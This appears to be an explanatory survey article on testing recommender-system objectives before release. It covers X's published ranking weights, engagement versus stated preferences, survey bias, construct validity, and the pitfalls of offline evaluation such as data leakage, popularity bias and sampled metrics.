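# Testing Recommender Objectives Before Deployment: Offline Metrics, Simulation and Their Validity

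## What a recommender's objective is and why it is tested before release

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a particular person will see from a collection too large to look through, and puts them in order. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next video, arrange news sites and suggest products in online stores. They use the person's past behaviour, facts about the person and features of the items. What counts as a good order depends on the system's *objective*, the quantity its builders have set it to maximise, such as clicks, watch time or predicted satisfaction. Anyone who believes that a different objective would serve users or society better needs to find out what effects it would have, preferably before releasing it to the public.

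### From thousands of items to one ordered list

A large recommender usually narrows its inventory in stages, because the models that predict behaviour best are too slow to run on every item. In *candidate generation*, fast methods select a small set of plausible items from an inventory that can contain billions, according to *E2E-GRec* (2025). In *ranking*, a slower, more accurate model scores each remaining item. A final re-ranking pass adjusts the list for things like variety, fairness or revenue. Some recommenders have more stages. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform whose logs *UniRec* (2026) analyses, successive stages cut 8,000 videos to 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6.

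X (formerly Twitter) is unusually well documented, because the company published much of its recommender code in 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe that version. About 1,500 posts enter, roughly half of them from accounts that the user follows, and a simple model trims the pool. A neural network then takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For every post it puts out a list of probabilities: that this user will reply, repost, like, click on the author's profile, watch the video, or react negatively. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

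$$S = w_{\text{reply}}\,p_{\text{reply}} + w_{\text{repost}}\,p_{\text{repost}} + w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}} + \dots$$

The post with the highest S goes on top. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The reply weight fell to 5.0 in the weights that X published in August 2026.

An invented example shows how much such a number can affect the ranking. Suppose three posts have reached the last stage for one user: an argument about a politician, a friend's photograph, and a long explainer on a housing law. The probabilities are the same in every column. In the last column, the builders have added a fourth term, the predicted probability that the user would answer "yes" to a survey asking whether they want more posts like this one, and given it a weight of 1.0.

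| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Survey "yes" | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 | Score, reply weight 5.0 plus survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.575** | 0.235 | 0.335 |
| Friend's photograph | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.355 | **0.270** | 0.620 |
| Housing explainer | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.295 | 0.210 | **0.810** |

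For the same user, the argument ranks first when replies have a weight of 13.5, but the photograph ranks above it once that weight drops below about 6.2. Adding the survey term puts the explainer first and the argument last.

Li and Gao distinguish predicting how a user will react, which can be right or wrong, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Predicting replies more accurately therefore doesn't settle whether replies deserve a weight of 13.5, 5.0 or zero. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that platforms often revisit that judgment, and X had already changed its published weights once by the time the commentary appeared. Users can also set weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose how much weight to give the values expressed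 in posts, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-based ones.

*Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaces the whole funnel with a single model but still orders items by a fixed-weight sum of task scores. Li and Gao propose an alternative to the plain weighted sum, a gate that keeps a post's score low until its predicted replies and quotations pass a threshold, so that many expected likes cannot make up for too few of them.

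### Policies and logs

A *policy* is the complete rule that turns a user and a set of items into a ranking. A new objective yields a new policy, but a policy includes much more than its objective. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced posts through a later release of X's code, where about 1,700 candidates pass through sourcing, ranking, filtering and mixing. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. One factor lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow; the code sets it to 0.75 by default, but the live system may use another value. X now also uses its language model, Grok, in moderation, annotation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. An outsider can therefore know the scoring formula and still be unable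 to reproduce the feed, and two platforms with identical weights could show people quite different things.

Every visit to a recommender leaves a record of who the user was, what the system showed and in which position, and what the user then did. The policy running at the time is the *logging policy*. In machine learning, the recorded outcome of showing an item is called the *reward*, whether or not it benefits anyone. For example, an angry reply is a reward if the builders count replies. The new policy under test, which the public has not yet seen, is the *candidate policy* (not to be confused with the candidate items in the funnel).

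Logs are plentiful and cheap, but they lack rewards for items that users never saw. If the logging policy gave replies a weight of 13.5, the user in the example saw the political argument at the top of the feed and may never have scrolled as far as the explainer. The log then holds a reward for the argument but none for the explainer, which is the item that the new objective would promote. Some rewards are also far rarer than others. In the Kuaishou data that *UniRec* uses, seven predicted responses feed the score, and their frequencies range from 38.2% down to 0.2%. The outcomes that a reformer cares about, especially survey answers, tend to be rare.

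### The recommender alignment problem

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, define the recommender alignment problem as making recommendations serve the goals of the system's users, its designers and the wider society. Logs do not directly measure any of these goals, so builders maximise something that the logs do record and hope that it correlates with what they want.

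Clickbait was one of the first recognised cases in which a recommender's objective did not match what its designers wanted. Early systems showed people whatever they were most likely to click on, which favoured sensational headlines over good articles. Designers responded by adding measures that are harder to game, such as the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, and later by training classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues see the same routine across many platforms. Designers notice and name a bad outcome, build a way to detect it, and then adjust the ranking to reduce it. Stray and colleagues object that this is reactive and that one fix can cause the next problem. For example, switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) relates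 the general problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Engagement can differ from what people say they want, more so for some kinds of post than others. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the first ten posts from the ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the political posts among them lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company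 looking only at time spent would have missed users' lower ratings of the political posts.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared 715 American users' stated values with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. Among those posts, the ones that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' values, at −0.150. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein says one reason platforms still rely on engagement is that it is easy to measure.

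Replies are an example of a measure that is hard to interpret. Li and Gao class them as slow, effortful behaviour and find that they make up a larger share of engagement with credible sources than with dubious ones (46.4% against 33.0%, among posts with the same total engagement). Epstein and colleagues find that liking and reposting fit people's values fairly well but replying does not, apparently because people reply to things that annoy them. Their evidence about replies is thin, because the study covered only 961 engagement events from 149 people and few of these were replies. They also say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The two findings could both hold, because credibility and agreement with one's values are different outcomes. If they do, X's cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 might make its recommendations less credible but closer to people's values, and inspecting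 the weights cannot show whether it did.

Asking users what they want does not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same posts by what each user said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell. But most of that fall came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, and hostility *towards* those opponents stayed about the same. Users may be content with a feed that society has some reason to object to. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which reports on a workshop with 18 participants, many from the large platforms, describes much unrealised potential in such signals and lists the quantity and quality of data among the main barriers to using them.

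### Why not try every idea on the public

The most direct way to learn what a new policy does is an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old policy or the new one and compares outcomes. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ systematically only in the policy. The difference in their average outcomes estimates the *treatment effect*, the change caused by switching from the old policy to the new one. If people open the app on an average of 4.00 days a week under the old policy and 4.02 under the new one, the estimated effect is 0.02 days a week.

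*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 attendees from 15 platforms and 4 universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 live experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 and Microsoft about 100,000. Live testing is therefore practical for large platforms, but they cannot use it for everything. Twitter's formula in April 2023 combined ten kinds of predicted engagement, and allowing just five possible values for each weight gives nearly ten million formulas.

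Live tests use up a platform's traffic quickly. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16σ²/δ² users in each group to detect an effect of size δ in an outcome whose standard deviation is σ. Detecting the 0.02-day effect above would take 160,000 users per group if the standard deviation were 2 days. If the outcome were instead a survey score with the same standard deviation and effect size, and one user in a hundred answered, the test would need 16 million users per group. Objectives meant to improve satisfaction or well-being are thus among those that need the most users to test live.

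Time is the next constraint. According to Sigerson and colleagues, experiments typically last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most run for two weeks or less. Companies care about results over quarters and years, so they mostly extrapolate these from short tests. The extrapolations usually get the direction right but sometimes fail for changes to content quality. Engineers must also build a version of the policy for each test that is fast and reliable enough for real users, and much of that work is wasted if the idea is bad.

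Testing a recommender after release may also affect the users in the test. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises research with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the ranked feed appeared to move political opinions in a conservative direction, an effect that persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. If that is right, ending an experiment does not necessarily undo its effects. Milli and colleagues point to earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps, though these measured a different outcome on different platforms. Carvalho calls testing in deployment costly, risky and arguably unethical, and argues for using models of users and society instead, illustrating the approach with a toy simulation.

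Researchers, regulators and small companies have no large platform to experiment on, so they depend on methods other than live tests. A platform also depends on these methods when it has to decide which few of its many ideas deserve a live test. *Offline evaluation*, which includes the first two methods in the table, uses recorded data and does not show users any new recommendations. Its value is contested. In 2021, Stray and colleagues reported a general sentiment that offline benchmarks were becoming less meaningful. The table includes the A/B test for comparison.

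| Method | What it needs | What it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring against held-out data | Logs, with one part set aside | Does the policy rank highly the items that people went on to choose? | People could choose only from what they saw |
| Off-policy evaluation (re-weighting old logs) | Logs, plus the probability with which the logging policy showed each item | What average reward would the candidate policy have earned? | No answer for items that the logging policy never showed |
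| Projection from short-term measures | Short-run effects, and past data linking them to later outcomes | What will the effect be in months or years? | The link may fail for a new kind of change |
| Simulation | A model of how users behave, built from equations or a language model | What happens as users and recommender keep responding to each other? | The result may come from the assumptions |
| Test with volunteers | Consenting users and a way to re-rank their feeds | How do real people react, and what do they say about it? | Small groups, often unlike the public |
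| A/B test | A live platform and a working version of the policy | What is the treatment effect on the users in the test? | Cost, delay and exposure of the public |

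## Deciding which outcomes the test should measure

All the methods above compare policies on some measured outcome, so the evaluator has to pick one first. Aims such as "better informed users" or "a less hostile feed" cannot be counted directly, and turning them into a number is called *operationalising* them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news site whose designers want readers to understand several political perspectives. The designers decide that more varied recommendations would help. They ask paid raters whether sample lists contain constructive contributions from several perspectives, and train a model on the raters' answers. Each step can make the measure a worse match for the aim, because raters may disagree about what is constructive, the model may misjudge lists, and variety may not make anyone more tolerant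 (the evidence on that is mixed).

Facebook's experience shows that optimising a proxy may not improve the outcome it stands for. In 2017 and 2018 the company changed several recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues described in 2021 as an explicit proxy for well-being. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a Facebook survey of 100,000 people then found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months.

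### Where the numbers come from

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as clicks and watch time | Very low, since platforms record it anyway | Every user and every item shown | Mixes interest with impulse, habit and annoyance |
| Survey answers | Users' time and patience | A tiny fraction of users and items | Depends on who answers and on the wording |
| Predicted survey answers | Surveys, plus a model that needs regular checking | Every user and item | Inherits the survey's biases and adds prediction errors |
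| Labels by people | Wages for every item, and sometimes strain on the raters | Few items, unevenly spread | Raters disagree, and their backgrounds affect their judgments |
| Labels by language models | Computing costs for every item | Any item with usable text | The model's own leanings, and missing context |

The same behaviour can mean different things. Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, reading time will overstate their satisfaction. Facebook has Show More and Show Less buttons, and Meta reports that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Such buttons give clearer feedback than likes, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use them.

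A platform can survey users directly about the outcome it wants to measure. Facebook, for example, randomly selects viewing sessions on its short-video feed and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the last video matched their interests. Answers depend heavily on wording. Participants in the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* had often seen clear differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

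The larger difficulty is that most people do not answer. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for one survey inside a product, and defines non-response bias as the average for the whole population minus the average among those who answered. If a share r of users answers, this works out as

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(\bar{y}_{\text{silent}} - \bar{y}_{\text{answered}}).$$

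At a response rate of 0.6%, the bias is 99.4% of the gap between users who answer and users who don't. Sending more surveys at the same response rate does not reduce it.

The usual remedy is to give more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. Suppose a platform surveys 5,000 frequent users and 5,000 occasional ones. Among the frequent users, 200 (4%) answer, and 160 of those are satisfied. Among the occasional users, 50 (1%) answer, and 25 of those are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 185 out of 250, or 74%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability of answering makes each frequent user who answers count as 25 people and each occasional user who answers count as 100, which lowers the estimate to 65%. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, apply this weighting at TikTok with a model that predicts whether a given user will submit a given survey, partly from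 how many surveys that user has submitted before.

Weighting survey responses works only if users who don't respond resemble respondents with the same recorded traits, which is often doubtful. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer how customers of a chat service would have answered had they responded, and concluded that most nonrespondents were probably dissatisfied, unlike the respondents. Nonresponse can also distort a comparison of two policies, because a candidate policy that drives unhappy users away, or makes them less willing to answer, will raise the average survey score even if no user is more satisfied.

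Many platforms train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares such a model with the company's earlier rules for inferring interest. Users agreed with 48.3% of the old rules' judgments that a video matched their interests, and with 63.2% of the model's. That is an improvement, but more than a third of the model's positive predictions were still wrong. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in answers.

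Predicted survey answers are more useful for ranking items than for judging the result. A policy that ranks by them will favour items whose scores are too high by mistake, so the average predicted score will overstate the policy's performance. The test needs new answers from real users. Meta collected these in an A/B test on more than 10 million people, where high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%.

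Labels are the natural choice when the aim concerns the content itself or people other than the user. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's suggested videos using viewing histories from 97 Americans. When told only to personalise, the models produced lists that were more relevant but ideologically narrower. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had already watched such material. When instructed to broaden viewpoints and demote such videos, all three models greatly reduced exposure to them, and the lists remained more relevant than YouTube's own order.

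The value of these results depends on how accurate the labels are. A language model's scores for political leaning correlated at 0.92 with human judgments. For conspiratorial or extreme content, the model flagged 88% of the videos that people had flagged, but people had flagged only 62% of the videos the model flagged. Agreement between the two human annotators was also limited, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before a third person settled their disagreements. Using a language model both to reorder and to label videos also risks repeating the same errors in both steps. No viewer saw the reordered lists, so the study measures their content but not how people would have reacted to them.

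### Construct validity

*Construct validity is* the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Three checks help establish it. Content validity requires the measure to cover all relevant parts of the concept. Convergent validity requires it to agree with accepted measures of the same or closely related things. Discriminant validity requires it to differ from measures of other things, since a "well-being score" that only tracks time spent provides no information beyond time spent.

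Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, ran such checks at Meta on a new survey question. It asks users how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two older questions, which asked whether a video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests.

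To check content validity, the researchers interviewed eight people, who mostly understood the question to be about coming back rather than about whether the video was good. Eight is few for a question used in 18 countries, but is within the usual range for this kind of interview. To check convergent validity, they averaged each user's answers within a type of content and correlated the averages. The new question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest. Averaging removes noise, so single answers would probably agree less closely.

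To test discriminant validity, the researchers checked whether those correlations changed with the content. For practical or motivational videos, the new question correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For subjects such as celebrities and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). It also overlapped little with likes, shares and other engagement. Adding the answer to a model that predicts whether a user will return the next day raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding the "worth your time" answer left it at 78%.

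This is good evidence that the question measures an intention to return, but much weaker evidence that it measures value to the user, because someone who opens an app compulsively could truthfully answer "very likely" every day. As a measure of well-being, the question would lack content validity because it does not cover mood, sleep or relationships. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results, which cover next-day returns and a 14-day experiment, do not establish longer-run value.

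### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, whose main results appeared earlier, shows how much can depend on what the evaluator measures. The participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it copied the top of each person's ranked feed, so that nobody saw the posts in advance. Participants then judged those posts and the latest ones from accounts they followed, about twenty in all, in shuffled order. They reported the emotions each author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also answered questions about partisanship and hostility.

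The chronological feed already reflects whom people choose to follow, so the difference between the feeds estimates what the ranking adds. Ranked posts were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Among political posts, authors expressed more anger in the ranked ones (0.75). Readers felt angrier after ranked posts (0.27) but also happier (0.12), so an evaluator who measured only happiness would have concluded that the ranking was good for people.

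A combined measure of hostility can hide which side is being attacked. The audit's main measure combines attacks on the reader's own side with attacks on the other side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by stated preference, scoring each post 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the reader wanted to see posts like it, and kept the ten highest. The combined measure fell, but almost entirely because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the re-ranked feed and the engagement feed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

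These re-rankings used only about twenty posts, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The readers sampled were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. GPT-4's labels gave qualitatively the same results as the readers' own, so the readers' politics are less likely to explain the findings about content.

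### How a perfect test can mislead

Suppose a platform randomly assigns five million users to each of two policies and counts replies. Under the candidate policy, daily replies per user rise from 1.00 to 1.02. With a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.0175 to 0.0225, so the policy almost certainly caused it. But if the aim was better conversation and the extra replies are quarrels, the policy has made things worse, and the confidence interval would be the same. Quadrupling the number of users would halve the interval's width, but it wouldn't make replies a better measure of good conversation.

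Even the right outcome can mislead if it is measured too early. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, a change that mainly affected clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

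### Stated or revealed preferences

Many of these choices reflect a dispute over whether to trust what people say they want (*stated* preferences) or what they do (*revealed* preferences). Economists have usually favoured behaviour, because people's answers may not predict it and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. The "worth your time" question fits this view, since the answers did not help predict whether people came back. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also partly supports it, finding that people's self-reported priorities did not improve predictions of which chatbot answers they would rank highest. But adding people's ratings from their other conversations did not detectably help either. The study is better evidence against asking for general priorities than against asking about particular items.

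The case for stated preferences is that much online behaviour is automatic. Stray and colleagues note that many people say they watch more television than they endorse in retrospect, and suggest showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to think and then asking how well it matched their goals. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows attract more engagement, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them.

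However, how well behaviour reflects people's stated values depends on the behaviour. In Epstein and colleagues' data from X, the values in posts that people reposted correlated with their stated values at 0.408 for Democrats and 0.284 for Republicans. For replies, the correlations were −0.070 and 0.056. On this limited evidence, reposts are a tolerable substitute for asking people what they value.

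Ranking by what people say they want on reflection does not always show them more from other groups. Milli and colleagues discuss a study by Agan and colleagues, which found that engagement ranking on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference instead showed people more posts from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side partly by choice, in which case asking them to think harder will not remove the preference.

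A test of whether a recommender benefits the user should give more weight to users' answers about particular items than to their quick or reactive behaviour. It should also measure retention, as a check on answers that users don't act on. Neither the answers nor the behaviour is enough to test whether the recommender protects other people, because both reflect the user's own preferences.

### What to write down before testing

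The evaluator should decide six things before seeing any results, so that nobody can later replace a disappointing outcome with a more favorable one. The entries below are an invented example for a policy meant to make political posts less hostile.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who open the app at least weekly, including those who ignore surveys |
| Outcome | Share of political posts shown that attack the reader's opponents, using model labels that people check on a random sample |
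| Horizon | Three months |
| Comparison policy | The ranking in use when the test begins |
| Smallest effect that matters | A fall of 0.05 standard deviations |
| Limits on harm | Harassment reports rise by no more than 1% overall and 3% in any listed group |

The result can depend on which policy the candidate is compared with. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal rankings already included quality measures. A candidate policy could therefore easily beat a chronological feed and still be worse than the current ranking. If the test has to end before the chosen horizon, the evaluator also needs a surrogate, a short-term measure used to predict the later effect.

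The smallest effect that matters determines how many people the test needs. Ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 measurements per group. If only 0.6% of people answer, the test must survey more than a million people in each group. Narrower outcomes are often easier to move. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

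*Guardrails* are limits on how much any other outcome may worsen before the policy fails the test. They need to cover groups of users as well as the average, since a 1% change across all users may reflect a 10% change for a tenth of them. For example, more diet videos in a feed may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

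## Scoring recommendations against held-out data

Once the outcome and the comparison policy are fixed, the test that takes the fewest resources uses only logs. The evaluator hides part of the log, has the new policy rank items without it, and checks whether the items people then chose rank near the top. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite an estimate that more than 70% of published recommender studies use offline evaluation.

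### The procedure

With a split by time, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date. Interactions before it are the training data, and interactions after it are the held-out test data. A slice just before the cutoff often serves for tuning the model's settings.
2. Train the model on the earlier part.
3. For each user with held-out interactions, score every item that was available at the time, leave out those the user has already chosen, and sort the rest.
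4. Count how many of the user's held-out items appear among the top k, and average over users.

Liu (2025), in *Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, gives formulas for the common scores. *Recall at k* is the share of a user's held-out items that reach the top k. It ignores their order, so many evaluators prefer *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), which gives less credit to items further down:

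$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here rel is 1 if the item in position i is among the user's held-out items and 0 otherwise. Users with many held-out items can reach a higher DCG than users with few. *Normalised* DCG, or nDCG, therefore divides each user's DCG by the highest value that any ordering could have given that user, so that a perfect list scores 1. (The division can reverse the order of two systems, as the next section explains.)

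The three posts from the earlier example show the calculation. The old policy has a reply weight of 13.5, and the new one adds the survey term.

| Position | Credit | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | Political argument | Housing explainer |
| 2 | 0.631 | Friend's photograph | Friend's photograph |
| 3 | 0.500 | Housing explainer | Political argument |

Suppose the user replied to the argument and liked the photograph, and the log records no reaction to the explainer. The old policy's DCG is 1.000 + 0.631 = 1.631, the highest possible, so its nDCG is 1. The new policy's DCG is 0.631 + 0.500 = 1.131, so its nDCG is 1.131/1.631 = 0.69. Recall at 2 is 1 for the old policy and 0.5 for the new one.

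### A home advantage for the old policy

The new policy scored lower because its top choice was the explainer, which the user may never have seen. Suppose instead that the user had seen all three posts and said in a survey that they wanted more like the photograph and the explainer but not the argument. With those answers as the held-out data, the new policy scores 1 and the old one 0.69. The two calculations differ only in the recorded reactions, not in the user's tastes.

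Held-out scoring measures how well a policy recovers past behaviour. This is an odd target even for an ordinary recommender, because a perfect predictor would recommend what people were going to choose anyway, as Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*. They still find the method satisfactory, arguing that skill at modelling behaviour correlates loosely with live performance. A later section examines the evidence.

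This defence is reasonable for a better way of predicting clicks, but much weaker for an objective meant to change what people do, because the old policy helped produce the behaviour in the log. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes two ways this happens. Some items get more exposure than others, and some tend to appear beside stronger competitors. A new objective that would greatly change people's feeds will tend to score badly whether or not the change is good.

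If a platform has survey answers, using them as the held-out outcome removes part of the disadvantage. But people only answer questions about items they saw, and at a response rate of 0.6%, most users have no held-out answer.

### Leakage from the future

Many studies don't split by time. Some hold out interactions at random, and others use *leave-one-out*, which hides each user's last interaction and trains on everything else. Leave-one-out keeps each user's own history in order, but users stop at different times. If Ana's last interaction was in 2015 and Ben's was in 2019, the model can use choices Ben made after 2015 to predict what Ana did in 2015. This is *leakage*, which means training on information that would not have existed when a live recommender made the prediction.

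In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of leakage by fixing the test year and adding later years to the training data. With five extra years of Yelp reviews, one model filled 5,205 of 61,860 recommendation slots with businesses that had not yet received their first review. Across four models and four datasets, the added data changed nDCG by between −35.5% and +89.5%. Leakage can raise a score, but it can also lower it, because items that do not exist yet take up recommendation slots and cannot be hits.

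Liu's thesis compares leave-one-out with a time-based version on four datasets. The average scores of nine models were between 16.5% and 90% lower with the time-based version. That version also leaves less training data, so Liu repeated the comparison with training sets of similar size. nDCG over the full catalogue still fell by 88.9% on MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, but by only 2.6% on Steam, a set of game reviews. Leakage therefore explains nearly all of the original drop on MovieLens-1M but little of the drop on Steam.

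It is less clear whether leakage also puts models in the wrong order. The usual measure of agreement between two orderings is *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both minus the share that are in opposite orders. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) compared leave-one-out with a realistic test in *Time to Split*. The realistic test predicts each interaction after a cutoff in turn. Over eight datasets, τ averaged 0.71, which means that about 86% of pairs kept their order. When they compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out came close to the realistic test. However, Liu found a case in which the worst model under leave-one-out was the best under the time-based split. A time split takes little extra work, so there is not much reason to risk using leave-one-out, yet 77.3% of the 75 recent papers that Gusak and colleagues checked used it.

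An evaluator can easily look for leakage by checking whether the training and test periods overlap, and whether any recommended item first appeared after the moment of the test. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit that automates such checks, finds leakage in 89% of test cases when it applies leave-one-out to Diginetica, an online shopping dataset.

Even a time split requires care in choosing the cutoff and which later choices to test. Gusak and colleagues put 90% of interactions before the cutoff, which left a test period of about a week for a music service but about three years for one set of film ratings. They also advise against testing only on a user's first choice after the cutoff, because it often begins a new visit and is unusually hard to predict.

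### Unseen items and popular ones

Standard scoring treats an item without a recorded reaction as irrelevant. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system therefore gets no credit for a good recommendation that is missing from the test data. These gaps can bias comparisons between policies because the logging policy and users' habits determine which items get a reaction. Random gaps would do little harm to comparisons, since they would lower every policy's score by a similar amount.

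Popular items get more exposure, collect more interactions and so make up more of the held-out data, which means a policy can score well by recommending them to everyone. Liu tested how much this matters by deleting test ratings and ranking 52 recommenders again. When the deletions were random, the new ranking agreed well with the original (τ above about 0.8). When the deletions depended on the items' popularity, τ fell as low as 0.3.

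Popular items are not necessarily bad recommendations, so it is better to ask people what they want than to simply penalise popularity. For *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025), 51 people judged how much they wanted to watch films that several algorithms had suggested. An algorithm that recommends the most popular films did poorly by these judgments.

Two checks help to detect the problem. One is to score a list of the most popular items, the same for everybody. If it does nearly as well as the candidate policy, the test is weak evidence about personalisation. The other is to count how many of each policy's top ten items the user had seen. If the count is seven for the old policy and two for the candidate, the candidate has few chances to score, and the comparison mostly measures how closely each policy resembles the one that produced the log. Some platforms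 reduce this bias by inserting a few random items into feeds and recording how users respond. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses logs of this kind from KuaiRand, a public dataset.

### Shortcuts that change the result

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computing, so many studies rank each held-out item against a random sample of perhaps 100 others. This makes the test far too easy. If a model ranks an item 1,490th out of 10,000, about 15% of the catalogue is above it, so about 15 of the 100 sampled items will be too, and the item will place around 16th. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that such an item has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20, although no user would scroll that far to find it in the full ranking.

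Sampling can also reverse the order of two models, because one may be better at the top of the list and the other better at avoiding terrible ranks. On one shopping dataset, Hidasi and Czapp found that model A beat model B by 8.1% on recall at 20 when both ranked every item, but was 4.7% worse with 100 sampled items. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, show that such reversals can persist even after averaging over many samples. They advise against sampling and offer corrections for those who can't avoid it. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies* (2021) reports that drawing popular items more often does not solve the problem either.

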